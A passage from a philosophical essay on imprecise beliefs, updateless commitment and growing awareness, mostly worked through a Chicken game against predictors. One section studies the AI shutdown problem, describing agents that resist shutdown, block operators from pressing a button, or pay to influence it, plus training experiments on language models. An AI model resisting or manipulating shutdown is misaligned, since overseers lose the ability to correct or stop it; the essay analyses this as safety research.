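Some of Petersen's results apply even to agents with very little foresight. Suppose an agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent, which means that they contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. If the agent knows what its options lead to, nobody can force it into a sure loss, even if it applies strong maximality one step at a time without looking ahead. But it could still end up with a sure loss through its own choices, for example by trading a painting for a holiday that it finds incomparable, and then trading the holiday for the same painting minus a dollar.

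A naive agent that uses DSM avoids this. Petersen proves that, under certainty, a plan the agent accepts now remains acceptable later, and that the agent's earlier self would have agreed with any continuation the agent later accepts. The result extends to uncertain outcomes if the agent's preferences are stable and the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Predictors violate the last condition because their moves depend on the agent's plans.

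Sophisticated choice can handle plan-dependent probabilities, but when an agent finds its later options incomparable, it can't predict which one it will choose. One remedy, called splitting, is to work through each possible later choice separately and compare the results. Petersen shows that strong maximality with splitting still allows an agent to miss a sure gain.

Elga's bets illustrate the failure. In one split, the agent will refuse B whether or not it accepts A. Accepting A alone is then incomparable with getting nothing, so the agent may refuse A. DSM removes this split, because an agent that has refused A must accept B. Petersen proves that a sophisticated agent using DSM is dynamically consistent even when probabilities depend on its plans.

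This kind of consistency is not enough to give Alice the benefit of dd. A sophisticated agent chooses only among plans it would carry out, and Alice would not carry out dd if she updates. DSM does not make her carry it out, because it never requires an agent to act against its current preferences, whereas resolute choice does. Petersen gives no formal proofs for resolute agents, reasoning that they never carry out a plan that was suboptimal from an earlier perspective.

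All of this assumes precise beliefs. Petersen starts from a theorem of Richard Bradley's that covers sets of probabilities, but assumes a single probability function to simplify the analysis, so the gaps in preference come from the agent's values. Clifton and DiGiovanni apply DSM to imprecise beliefs. This extension seems safe for Elga's bets, since the agent learns nothing between them and its credal set gives the same incomplete ranking of the plans throughout. Petersen's proofs do not cover a credal set that changes as the agent learns. An updateless agent avoids part of this difficulty because it keeps ranking policies by its initial set.

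Petersen's later paper *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, listed on PhilPeople, characterises the most permissive preference-based rule of its kind for agents with incomplete but transitive preferences.

### Foresight without a commitment

In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, a reply to Elga, Jake Chandler considers an agent that knows that both bets are coming, that its beliefs about H will not change, and that it will choose rationally and remember what it did. Under maximality or E-admissibility, this foresight alone does not stop the agent from refusing both bets.

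Γ-maximin does not allow this. With Elga's range, an agent that had refused A would also refuse B, whose expected value could be as low as −$7.50, and would end up with nothing. An agent that had accepted A would also accept B, because accepting guarantees $5 while refusing could leave it with an expected loss of $5. The agent foresees both outcomes when it is offered A, so it accepts A and then B. A fixed second-stage rule can therefore replace a commitment here, but only because the agent can foresee how it will apply the rule to the next bet.

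### Why honour an earlier pick?

Elga considers several ways to stop an agent from refusing both bets and rejects them all. One is for the agent's beliefs to narrow when it acts. Refusing A would make it at least 60% confident of H, so it would then accept B. Elga objects that, on this proposal, a person who could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket would have to become confident of rain by putting on the poncho, although their choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

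Another proposal has the agent plan to accept B when it refuses A, and then follow the plan. Elga's objection concerns Sally, who cares only about money. Suppose she is offered B in two situations, one where she has already refused A and one where she was never offered A. Her beliefs about H are the same in both, and so are the consequences of accepting or refusing B. Elga concludes that she can't be rationally required to accept B in the first situation if she may refuse it in the second. He finds a rule against breaking plans no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors if breaking the plan doesn't affect anything she cares about.

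This argument relies on separability, the principle that an agent partway through a series of choices should choose as if the series had started there. An updateless agent already violates separability when it pays $100 in counterfactual mugging, because from that point on it can only lose by paying. So Elga's objection is a reason to reject updatelessness altogether, not a special problem for updateless agents with credal sets.

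An agent can also have a milder reason to keep to its pick. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley discusses a puzzle by the philosopher Brian Hedden. One box contains a ticket for a safari and another a ticket for a scuba holiday. On Monday a person puts $50 into one of the boxes, and on Tuesday they take one box. They find the holidays incomparable, even with $50 added to one of them. If they put the money in the safari box and then take the scuba box, they get the scuba holiday without the $50 they could have had with it.

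Each choice seems permissible, but the combination wastes free money. Seamus Bradley responds that not every maximal option is permissible. When an agent's preferences don't settle a choice, it still needs a way to pick, and some ways are more rational than others. The agent should make picks that fit its earlier ones. Putting the $50 in the safari box commits the person to taking that box, much as asserting something commits a speaker to its logical consequences, even those the speaker hasn't thought of.

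Such a commitment requires little of the agent, who only has to take one of two options between which it has no preference. Seamus Bradley compares it to a policy of regular exercise, which is worthwhile even though there is no strong reason to exercise on any particular Tuesday. Following dd after the predictor has dared requires much more, since Alice knows she would lose less by swerving. An agent willing to do that has little reason to refuse the less demanding commitment.

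### Branches that never meet

If the agent remembers its past acts, it can avoid refusing both of Elga's bets. An updateless agent also faces a version of the problem that it could not detect from a record of its acts. Maximality permits Alice to follow dd, ds or the policy of always swerving. Suppose she waits to see the predictor's move before she picks a policy, and would pick "always swerve" if it swerved and dd if it dared. She would then be following the one policy that maximality excludes, which is to swerve if the predictor swerves and dare if it dares.

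Alice sees only one move, so she performs only one of these acts, and some permissible policy prescribes it. The bad combination consists of that act and the one she would have performed after the other move. A predictor responds to her whole policy, so the combination still affects her payoff. She therefore needs to settle on a policy before she sees the move, or pick in a way that would give the same policy after either move.

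### Copies in separate rooms

An agent that is a computer program may also run in several copies at once. Suppose two copies cannot communicate. One faces Bet A and the other faces Bet B, and both care about the combined winnings. If each picks a permissible policy for the pair, they may together refuse both bets, as a forgetful agent might. Remembering past acts doesn't help, because neither copy's act is in the other's past.

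Exact ties cause the same trouble for agents with a single prior. Suppose two copies each have a left and a right button, and they win $200 if they press the same one and nothing otherwise. Both pressing left is exactly as good as both pressing right. If the copies pick independently and at random, they fail half the time and win $100 on average, so independent picking lowers the average, unlike with Elga's bets. A designer could break the tie by adding a cent to the prize for the left button. Small bonuses do not work in general for incomparable policies, so copies with a credal set need some other way to pick the same one.

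An agent could keep to one policy by remembering which one it chose. If it chooses before anyone copies it, every copy inherits the record. This takes little effort, and the choice can be arbitrary. But it fails if the agent loses the record or if the copies separate before the choice is made.

The agent could also bind itself physically, for example by instructing a broker to place both bets or by handing control to a device that can carry out only one policy. Its later calculations then make no difference, so it needs no motive to comply, but it must have access to such a device in time. Chandler points out that rationality cannot require an agent to be able to bind itself, because that would be a demand on the world to provide certain options. Binding also prevents the agent from revising its policy if it later discovers a possibility it had missed.

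Copies that have already separated, with no shared record and no device, need a rule that each can compute alone and that gives them all the same result. The rule can be arbitrary, such as taking the first permissible policy in alphabetical order. If both copies label the plans as in the table, both choose "A only", so one accepts Bet A and the other refuses Bet B. A pseudorandom number generator also works if every copy starts it from the same seed, but a separate coin toss in each room does not.

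Besides running the same rule, the copies must apply it to the same question. Suppose each copy applies Γ-maximin only to the bet in its own room. One refuses Bet A because it could be worth as little as −$5, and the other refuses Bet B because it could be worth as little as −$7.50. If they instead apply Γ-maximin to the four plans for the pair, they accept both bets and are guaranteed $5. The midpoint rule and minimax regret also select this plan. The copies therefore have to compare whole policies, start from the same credal set, and leave out of the calculation anything that only one of them has observed.

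Such copies need a tie-breaking rule that they can all reproduce, but it can choose arbitrarily among the permissible policies. A deterministic program may already contain a rule like this, even if nobody designed one, for example if it always keeps the first permissible policy its search finds. The designer still has to make sure that the search runs in the same order in every copy.

### Whether a later self has to comply

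Some philosophers, including Levi, have held that refusing both of Elga's bets can be rational. Elga reports that Levi thought it too rigid to require an agent to keep the same probability judgements from one choice to the next.

Hedden makes a more general argument in *Reasons without Persons* for time-slice rationality, the view that the relation between a person's earlier and later selves is no different in kind, for the purposes of rational evaluation, from the relation between two people. Lenman quotes the view's two central claims in *Reasons without Humans*. The first is that all requirements of rationality are synchronic, meaning they concern how things are at a single time. The second is that a person's beliefs about their own attitudes at other times should play the same role as their beliefs about other people's attitudes.

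If this is right, Sally has no duty to accept Bet B just because she refused Bet A. She is in the same position as someone who takes over after a stranger has refused A. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) uses a related idea against Dutch book arguments, holding that a theory of rationality should evaluate decisions rather than ordinary actions. Two decisions can each be faultless even if together they cost the agent $5, just as two strangers can each reasonably refuse a bet without coordinating.

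The reply weakens the case for remembering a pick, because a record of what an earlier self picked has no authority over the present one. It does much less to weaken the case for a fixed rule. An updateless agent that consults its prior, applies its rule and acts on the result is following an instruction about its present state, which doesn't depend on what an earlier self chose. Even if an agent treats other stages of itself as other people, it still needs to coordinate with them, just as drivers who have no reason to prefer one side of the road still have a good reason to use the side that everyone else uses.

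This answer works best for copies that act at the same time. When Sally considers Bet B, she has already made her choice about Bet A. If she considers only what she can still win, she gains nothing more by coordinating with that earlier choice. An updateless agent has a reason to accept B because it still evaluates the whole policy from its prior, but Hedden's view does not require anyone to reason that way.

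*Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that Hedden's view leaves out at least one norm that applies over time, which is to fill in the details of partial plans. A policy is in principle complete, but an agent with very many possible observations could probably store only an outline of its policy, and its later selves or copies would have to fill in the rest in compatible ways.

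## Does committing amount to adopting a single prior?

Suppose Alice picks dd from her credal set, records the choice and sticks to it. An agent with an exact prior of p(C) = 0.05 would also follow dd, and a predictor that examined both agents would find the same policy. If the two always behave alike, Alice's imprecise beliefs seem to make no difference once she has committed.

### Finding a prior that fits

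The earlier minimax argument also shows why an agent that avoids sure losses behaves as if it had a single prior. Let M now contain every possible distribution, not just those in Alice's credal set. One policy beats another under every distribution only if it does better in every state. So if no mixture of the available policies does better than Alice's policy in every state, her policy maximises expected utility under some distribution. Statisticians call results of this kind complete class theorems.

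In the Chicken game, dd fits every value of p(C) from 0 to 0.1, including values such as 0.01 that Alice's credal set excludes. Further decisions narrow this range. Suppose Alice must also state a probability r that the predictor is crazy, and pay 125(1 − r)² if it is crazy and 125r² if it isn't. Her expected payment is lowest when r equals p(C), so an agent with an exact prior would state that prior. (This example and the later calculations for Alice are new to this report.)

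| Plan | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Follow dd and state 0.14 | −2.45 | −102.45 |
| Follow ds and state 0.10 | −2.25 | −102.25 |

Following dd is permissible on its own, and so is stating 0.14, which is in Alice's range. But if she does both, she does 0.2 worse against either type than if she had followed ds and stated 0.10. If she can also randomise, she can follow dd without such losses only if she states 0.1 or less. Once she settles on one of those numbers, say 0.05, only one value of p(C) is consistent with all her choices.

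### Whether that prior has to be a reasonable one

In the discussion of *Winning isn't enough*, Finnveden proposed that the prior that fits an agent's whole policy must belong to its credal set. Finnveden argued that an agent should give a nonzero probability to being asked to bet on any given question, so its policy has to specify the odds in advance. Those odds must match the prior that fits the rest of its behaviour, just as Alice's stated probability had to match dd, or the policy will be dominated. The agent may bet only at odds inside its credal set, so the prior must be in the set too. Finnveden granted that some bets would be hard to settle even afterwards, but thought that bets bearing indirectly on the same questions would have a similar effect.

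DiGiovanni's main reply was that this prior is only a mathematical device for describing a pattern of choices. It can fit everything the agent does without being a distribution that would be reasonable as a belief.

DiGiovanni also objected that the step about permissible odds assumes a convex credal set. Suppose someone's probabilities for a claim run from 0.2 to 0.49 and from 0.51 to 0.7. Under a payment scheme like Alice's, maximality permits this person to state 0.5, because any lower number would be worse under all the probabilities above 0.5, and any higher number would be worse under all those below 0.5. So the person may bet at 0.5 although no member of the set gives the claim that probability.

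The value 0.5 does lie in the set's convex hull, which contains the members and all their weighted averages. Averaging two distributions gives each policy the same weighted average of its two expected utilities, so a policy that has higher expected utility than another under every member of a set also has it under every weighted average. Maximality therefore permits the same policies for a set as for its hull. If the set is closed and the agent can randomise, each permissible policy is best under some prior in the hull. Finnveden's conclusion then holds for the hull, but not for every credal set.

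DiGiovanni knew of no argument that credal sets should be convex, and even if there were one, saw no need to treat the blends of distributions that convexity would add as reasonable beliefs. For example, some reasonable distributions may imply that working on shrimp welfare does great good in the long run, and others that it does great harm. The work might be best only under a distribution that makes the long-run effects almost cancel out, and that distribution might be merely a blend of the others.

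Alice's range has no gap to appeal to, so she needs DiGiovanni's main reply, which seems sound. If she states 0.05 alongside dd, she could just as well have stated 0.08, and picking one number taught her nothing about predictors. Anyone who defines a belief as a disposition to bet has to say that this arbitrary choice gave her an exact belief. That resembles the view Elga rejected, on which a person becomes confident of rain by putting on a poncho.

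### Closing the gaps in an agent's preferences

AI safety researchers have had a similar argument about preferences, because one proposal for keeping AI systems under control depends on the outcome. Thornley's version of the shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent that prefers a long run to a short one has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. This lack of preference can't be exact indifference, because any small improvement to the long run would then make the agent prefer it.

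John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with such gaps has an incentive to close them. Their example is a committee of two, John and David, choosing a pizza. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Each can veto a swap, so they never swap mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

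Before any offers arrive, John and David can sign a contract. With some probability John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy, and with some probability David gives up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. With the right probabilities, they get anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. The contract also gives the committee a more complete ranking of pizzas. Wentworth and Lorell offer this as an intuitive argument, not a rigorous proof, and conclude that agents with incomplete rankings will tend to bind or modify themselves until a utility function describes their behaviour.

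The contract helps because the committee otherwise considers one swap at a time. An agent that compares whole plans can reject wasteful plans without a contract. Petersen designed DSM for such agents, and *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* considers whether they would still come to behave, over many choices, as if their preferences were complete. Petersen calls this worry trammelling.

The reply, which Petersen wrote with Eric Chen, distinguishes what an agent's preferences permit, what they require and what the agent actually does. For example, a mule might be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water that lies in a different direction. Once it starts walking, an observer can predict which one it will reach, but the mule is carrying out an arbitrary pick and hasn't acquired a preference. Petersen and Chen conclude that later choices produce no trammelling that was not "already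 baked into the initial choice of plans". Petersen notes that the argument is conceptual. The formal results on trammelling concern agents that don't foresee all their decisions.

Wentworth commented that this only moves the trammelling to time zero. The agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences. For the shutdown problem, Wentworth saw no point in distinguishing what the agent has to do from what it actually does. The agent might pick a plan in which the button stays unpressed, and then stop its operators from pressing it.

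Petersen agreed that having several permissible plans doesn't make an agent safe, but denied that picking one makes its preferences complete. Suppose an agent can't compare B with either A or A+, a slightly better version of A. Offered all three, it takes B. If this showed that it preferred B to A+, it would have to take B the next time it was offered the same options, but it might take A+.

Another commenter raised a more difficult case, in which an agent that holds A can swap it for B and later swap B for A+. If the agent looks ahead, it can't keep A, because A+ is better and within reach, so it has to accept B first, although it can't compare B with A. Now suppose that the button is pressed in B and unpressed in A and A+. The agent might let itself be switched off for a while because it has arranged to start again in better circumstances. Petersen replied that the agent could still end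 up with either A+ or B, so neither had become mandatory. That is true, but the agent still has a reason to pass through B to reach A+, even with a gap between A and B.

### Paying to influence the button

Wentworth later restated the problem in terms of behaviour. The agent should give up nothing to get the button pressed or to keep it unpressed, but should still make sacrifices for better results within each case. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, argues that agents without preferences between trajectories of different lengths can behave this way. A competent agent gives some probability to every possible length whatever it does, so its actions only make early shutdown more or less likely.

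| Option | Probability of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. But resisting means one fewer paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late, and its only other effect is to make a longer run more likely. Thornley argues that an agent with no preference between shorter and longer runs won't give up a paperclip for that. In reply to the worry about trammelling, Thornley added that trammelling can fill gaps in an agent's preferences but can't reverse a preference the agent already has, such as its preference here for allowing shutdown.

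Some options are better if shutdown is early and worse if it is late. Thornley derives a rule for comparing them that adds up an option's expected utility at each possible length of time before shutdown, ignoring how likely each length is. Allowing shutdown then scores 1 + 3 = 4, and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2. The agent in effect gives each length a fixed weight that its actions can't change, so it can rank its options by a single set of weights and still allow shutdown. Wentworth's concern therefore applies to only some ways of completing an agent's preferences.

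Thornley's argument uses a principle that doesn't follow from having a credal set. The principle is that an agent with no preference among some options should not pay to make one of them more likely. In Thornley's example, a customer gets a free ice cream, and a spinning wheel decides the flavour. If the customer has no preference among the flavours, there is no point in bribing the seller to bias the wheel.

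But maximality permits Alice to pay to influence which policy she follows. Suppose a fair coin will decide between dd and ds, and she can pay 0.1 to raise the chance of dd to 90%. Paying raises her expected payoff by 0.22 if p(C) is 0.02 and lowers it by 0.3 if p(C) is 0.15. She has no preference between the policies because she can't tell which is better, and biasing the coin might help. A designer therefore couldn't rely on imprecise beliefs alone to stop an agent from paying to influence a shutdown button.

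Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested whether training can produce the restraint that Thornley wants. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), they trained two small language models to choose at random between the best short run and the best long run. They then offered the models chances to make a later shutdown more likely, but accepting meant a lower score no matter when shutdown came. The average probability of accepting fell from 0.62 to 0.30 in one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in the other, so the training carried over only partly to this new kind of choice. Each test was a single decision, so the results don't show whether trammelling would appear over a long series of decisions.

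Such restraint may also give up a lot. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that running longer is often worthwhile because the agent can do more good. In a simple game where pressing a button gives the agent time to collect more coins, an agent trained to be neutral presses it only half the time, however many coins it loses by not pressing.

### Alice and an agent with an exact prior

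Let Beth be an agent whose prior probability for a crazy predictor is exactly 0.05. Once Alice has committed to dd, she and Beth make the same move whatever the predictor does. If Alice's policy also covers stated probabilities, and she picked 0.05, they also state the same probability.

Alice and Beth differ before Alice commits. Beth has to follow dd, but Alice could pick ds. If a designer started a thousand copies of each and let them pick independently at random, every Beth would follow dd and many Alices would not. Petersen's distinction therefore matters to anyone who has to predict Alice's policy before she picks it. Wentworth is right that the distinction makes no difference within the game to someone who meets Alice afterwards and knows her policy.

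An unplanned offer can make Alice's and Beth's choices differ again. Suppose that, before the predictor examines them, someone offers a payment of 0.6 to any driver who follows ds. Under Beth's prior, ds is now worth −0.4 and dd −0.5, so she has to switch to ds. Alice can stay with dd, since only a payment above 0.8 would rule it out for her.

If Alice refuses 0.6, a single prior can still describe her, provided it is 0.04 or lower. It takes at least two offers to rule out every single prior. Suppose she accepts 0.3 to follow ds in one game and refuses 0.6 to follow it in another, where the probability of a crazy predictor is the same. Accepting 0.3 fits only values of p(C) of at least 0.07, and refusing 0.6 fits only values of at most 0.04. But refusing the 0.3 and accepting the 0.6 would have made her 0.3 better off in expectation at every value of p(C), so maximality would have excluded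 her actual choices if she had planned for both offers. Her imprecise beliefs can therefore produce a pattern that no single prior fits only in choices her policy doesn't cover, and she resembles an agent with an exact prior more closely as her policy covers more.

Becoming aware of new possibilities has a similar effect. Suppose that before seeing any move, Alice and Beth become aware of a third type of predictor, which resents threats. It dares against anyone who follows dd and swerves for anyone who follows ds, so dd gets −10 against it and ds gets 0. Both agents give this type a prior probability of 0.06 and keep their old ratios of crazy to normal predictors. For Beth, dd is now worth −1.07 and ds is worth −0.94, so if she is open-minded she switches to ds. For Alice, ds is also worth −0.94, but dd is worth −0.79 at the low end of her range, so it remains permissible. If she had replaced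 her credal set with the single value 0.05 when she committed, she would have had to switch too.

Alice and Beth would also justify their commitments differently. Beth can say that dd is better than ds by 0.5, and she would give up as much as 0.5 to be able to commit to dd. Alice can say only that her evidence doesn't exclude dd and that she had to commit to something, so she has no grounds to advise someone with the same evidence to follow dd.

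## What happens to the commitment when awareness grows

In the Chicken example from *Open-minded updatelessness*, Alice commits to daring before she has thought of crazy predictors, and she thinks of them only when a predictor dares. She could ignore this possibility and keep following the policy she chose from her old prior. Macé and colleagues call such an agent closed-minded. It behaves consistently over time, but it never corrects a prior that left out something important. Sometimes it can't follow its old policy, for example if it discovers that the rules of the game forbid the move it had planned.

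### Rebuilding the prior

Under ex-ante optimal open-minded updatelessness (EA-OMU), an agent rebuilds its prior whenever its awareness grows. It then rules out any policy that conflicts with what it has already done, uses the rebuilt prior to choose the best remaining policy, and follows it from then on.

To rebuild her prior, Alice has to ask how likely she would have considered crazy predictors if she had thought of them before the game. That may be hard, because in this example she thinks of new types only when a predictor dares, so she would never think of a type that gives way for some peculiar reason. *Cluelessness*, which summarises DiGiovanni's 2025 essays on unawareness, warns that people discover new hypotheses in systematically biased ways, and Alice has to allow for this kind of bias.

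In the formal model, Alice may see the predictor swerve, see it dare while she is still unaware of the crazy type, or see it dare and become aware of that type. Her policy needs a third letter to cover all three situations. Under ddd she always dares, and under dds she swerves only if she has become aware of the crazy type. The normal predictor is fully aware from the start and predicts all three moves, including the one for a situation Alice can't yet imagine.

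Suppose her rebuilt prior gives the crazy type a probability of exactly 0.12. Then ddd is worth −1.2 and dds is worth −1, so she has to switch to swerving. The normal predictor foresees the switch and dares, which makes her think of the crazy type and swerve. She gets −1 against a predictor that would have swerved if she had been certain to keep daring.

### Exploitation

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary can gain from the agent's growing awareness. Two conditions must hold. First, the adversary's best policy makes the agent aware of something new. Second, the policies the agent then considers best do worse against that adversary than the ones it considered best before, with both sets judged from the agent's new state of awareness.

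An unexploitable variant, UE-OMU, behaves like EA-OMU unless revising its policy would make the agent exploitable. In that case, the agent keeps to the policies it found acceptable before its awareness grew, so in Chicken it continues to dare.

When the probability of a crazy predictor is 0.12, no policy is both ex-ante optimal and unexploitable. Switching leaves Alice 1 worse off against a normal predictor and 9 better off against a crazy one. Exploitability depends only on the loss, so switching is exploitable. But it is also ex-ante optimal, because its expected gain is 0.12 × 9 − 0.88 × 1, or 0.2. In general, the two aims conflict when an adversary can prompt a policy change that hurts the agent in the cases where the adversary prompts it, but helps the agent on average across all the cases it might have faced.

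Macé and colleagues prefer EA-OMU because they think UE-OMU gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. Their view is persuasive in this example. If Alice had known about both types from the start and had the same prior, she would still have chosen to swerve and the normal predictor would still have dared, so exploitation leaves her no worse off than full awareness would have. And if she gave the two types equal probability, UE-OMU would have her follow a policy worth −5 when she could have had one worth −1.

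An EA-OMU agent might still decide to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues list three possible reasons: open-mindedness may take more computation, it may lead the agent to beliefs or preferences it doesn't currently endorse, or others may respond better to a fixed policy.

### When the rebuilt prior is a set

Existing theories of awareness growth are unlikely to give Alice an exact number. Under one popular principle, reverse Bayesianism, an agent preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the possibilities it already knew about. Alice knew about only one type of predictor, so she has no ratio to preserve, and the principle doesn't determine how much probability to give the new type. Critics also argue that the principle fails as a general rule, because a new possibility can be evidence about how the old ones compare. The standard arguments for how to respond to new evidence all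 support the same rule, but Pettigrew finds that they support different rules when applied to new awareness.

DiGiovanni's essays go further and argue that unawareness makes beliefs imprecise. They concern impartial altruism, which requires comparing the total consequences of actions across the cosmos. *Cluelessness* argues that a person who prefers one action to another on these grounds needs some reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves would assign the preferred action a higher expected value. If their understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they have no such reason, and DiGiovanni thinks our understanding is that coarse. Other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide choices.

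Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill object that people who are unaware of some possibilities simply lack information, as they do under ordinary uncertainty, and can still make trade-offs. DiGiovanni replies that under ordinary uncertainty people can at least specify the outcomes they are trading off. Ngo points out that people also face unawareness in everyday decisions, and presumably aren't clueless about those. The answer is that two actions become incomparable only when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details.

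Alice's problem is much smaller, but it can meet this condition. Suppose she gives crazy predictors a probability of exactly 0.05 and reserves another 0.06 for types she hasn't thought of. Against an undiscovered type, daring could be better than swerving by as much as 1, or worse by as much as 10 if the type gives way to people who are willing to swerve and crashes into people who are not. Daring is ahead by 0.89 − 0.45, or 0.44, when she counts only the known types. When she includes the others, the result could be anywhere from 0.50 in favour of daring to 0.16 against it. An exact probability for the crazy type therefore doesn't settle the choice.

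Even with no allowance for undiscovered types, EA-OMU has no single optimal policy to prescribe under the original range of 0.02 to 0.15 for p(C). Alice could pick again from the permissible policies, apply a second-stage rule to the new set, or keep her old policy until some alternative is better under every prior in the set. None of the works discussed here applies EA-OMU to a credal set, so these repairs and the figures for them are new.

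### Picking again, or applying a rule again

If Alice picks again, she may keep daring or switch to swerving. Switching at 0.12 was at least worth 0.2 to her in expectation. With the full range, she may give up her advantage over normal predictors even though her credal set doesn't favour the change.

Picking again can also waste something she has already paid for. Suppose that while she was unaware of crazy predictors, she bought a sponsorship contract for 0.1 that pays 0.15 if she dares, which looked like an easy profit. After she thinks of crazy predictors, EA-OMU lets her consider only policies that begin with buying the contract.

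| Policy | p(C) = 0.02 | p(C) = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the contract and keep daring | −0.15 | −1.45 |
| Buy the contract and switch to swerving | −1.10 | −1.10 |
| Don't buy it, and swerve | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The two policies still open to Alice are incomparable, so she may pick the one worth −1.10. But that policy is worse under every prior than swerving without the contract, which she could have done. An agent with a single prior can also regret a purchase after its awareness grows, but only if its new prior favours a different policy. Alice can end up with the loss even when her new credal set doesn't favour a different policy.

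A second-stage rule removes the arbitrariness, but the policy selected then depends on the rule. Γ-maximin selects swerving once the upper end of the range passes 0.1, so it makes Alice easier to exploit than the other rules do. The midpoint rule and minimax regret (in the version that compares priors) both select daring for her current range. Both would select swerving if the upper end rose above 0.18, so a modest revision could still reverse her policy.

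One advantage of applying a rule again, rather than keeping the old policy, is that two agents with the same awareness, credal set and options reach the same answer, whatever they were doing before. An agent that has lost the record of its earlier commitment can therefore still work out what to do.

### Keeping the old policy

Economists have studied agents that stay with what they have unless they have a reason to change. In the 1986 discussion paper *Knightian Decision Theory*, Bewley dropped the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of options and added what he called an inertia assumption, which says that the agent gives up the status quo only for an alternative it prefers. His aim was to make rigorous the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. The central problem in the published version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), is how to state the inertia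 assumption precisely and defend its rationality. Hill (2018) cites Bewley's theory as an example of using incomplete preferences to model the tendency to stick to the status quo.

For an updateless agent, the natural status quo is the policy it was following when its awareness grew. With inertia, the agent keeps that policy as long as maximality permits it, that is, unless a single alternative has higher expected utility under every prior in the rebuilt set.

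The table compares the repairs for Alice, who starts out committed to daring and has not bought the contract.

| Rebuilt p(C) | Value of daring | Value of swerving | Picking again | Γ-maximin | Midpoint | Inertia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.12 | −1.20 | −1 | Swerve | Swerve | Swerve | Swerve |
| 0.02 to 0.15 | −0.20 to −1.50 | −1 | Either | Swerve | Dare | Dare |
| 0.12 to 0.30 | −1.20 to −3.00 | −1 | Swerve | Swerve | Swerve | Swerve |
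| 0.09 to 0.90 | −0.90 to −9.00 | −1 | Either | Swerve | Swerve | Dare |

If Alice has a range of 0.02 to 0.15 and inertia, she keeps daring. The normal predictor foresees this and gives way, so it doesn't exploit her, and her policy is still permissible under her rebuilt credal set. As before, she crashes if she meets a crazy predictor.

The conflict between the two aims returns when Alice's range is 0.12 to 0.30. Swerving is then better under every prior, by at least 0.2 and at most 2, so she switches and the normal predictor takes advantage of the switch. UE-OMU would keep her daring, even though daring is worse by that much. In this game, inertia protects her from exploitation whenever the lower end of her range is 0.1 or less. More generally, an agent that keeps its old policy doesn't meet the definition of exploitability, so an agent with inertia is exploitable only if some alternative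 beats its old policy under every prior it now takes seriously.

If someone pressed Alice for a single number, she might say 0.12 while still thinking the evidence supports the whole range from 0.02 to 0.15. If she had to treat 0.12 as her prior, she would switch and the normal predictor would exploit her. Whether she dares or swerves therefore depends on the distinction that *Should you go with your best guess?* draws between a forced estimate and an actual belief.

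Greater imprecision therefore makes Alice harder to exploit, which is suspiciously convenient. She shouldn't widen her range just to protect her commitment, since an open-minded prior is supposed to be the one she should have had. A more serious problem is that inertia preserves the old policy if even one prior in the set favors it, however badly it does under the others. In the last row of the table, daring is better by 0.1 at one end of the range and worse by 8 at the other, yet Alice keeps daring.

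Another objection is that Alice chose to dare only because she hadn't thought of crazy predictors, and it seems odd to give that choice special weight once she knows it rested on a mistake. Suppose another driver starts out aware only of crazy predictors. He commits to swerving, since daring would mean a certain crash. When he discovers normal predictors and settles on the same range as Alice, inertia keeps him swerving, and both types dare against him. The two drivers now have the same beliefs and payoffs but follow different policies because they discovered the types in a different order.

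That dependence on history is hard to reconcile with EA-OMU, which is meant to make agents do what they should have committed to at the outset. A defender of inertia can reply that the old policy only settles a choice that the rebuilt prior leaves open. On this view, Alice is keeping an arbitrary pick and has no better reason to switch than to stay. This defends inertia as a permissible second-stage rule but doesn't show that Alice is required to use it. The other driver would do better to drop inertia if he has any further reason to prefer daring.

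Inertia also needs some additions before an agent can use it. If the old policy prescribes an act that turns out to be impossible, the agent might adopt the closest policy it can carry out, as Macé and colleagues suggest for closed-minded agents. An alternative can also beat the old policy without being permissible. With a range of 0.12 to 0.30, tossing a fair coin between daring and swerving is better than daring under every prior, but swerving is better still. So when Alice leaves her old policy, she should move only to a permissible one. If several are permissible, inertia doesn't determine which to adopt, so she has to pick one or use another rule.

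### Options discovered along the way

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* considers a different kind of awareness growth, in which the agent discovers new options. The agent thinks it has reached the end of a series of choices and then finds another choice to make. Its earlier options may now look different because of where they could have led.

Petersen extends Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM) to cases where the agent's awareness grows, with a rule called Global-DSM. The agent applies DSM to the choices it now faces, but it also rules out anything worse than an option it knew it could have had before. Suppose the agent can't compare A and B, and it takes A. It then discovers that it can swap A for a slightly worse version of B. It can't compare this version with A either, but it knew earlier that it could have had B itself, so Global-DSM requires it to keep A.

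The same reasoning applies to Alice's sponsorship contract. Buying the contract and then swerving is worse under every prior than swerving without it, so Global-DSM excludes that policy. Alice therefore keeps daring after she buys the contract, and she doesn't need inertia to do so. If she never bought it, the rule permits both daring and swerving.

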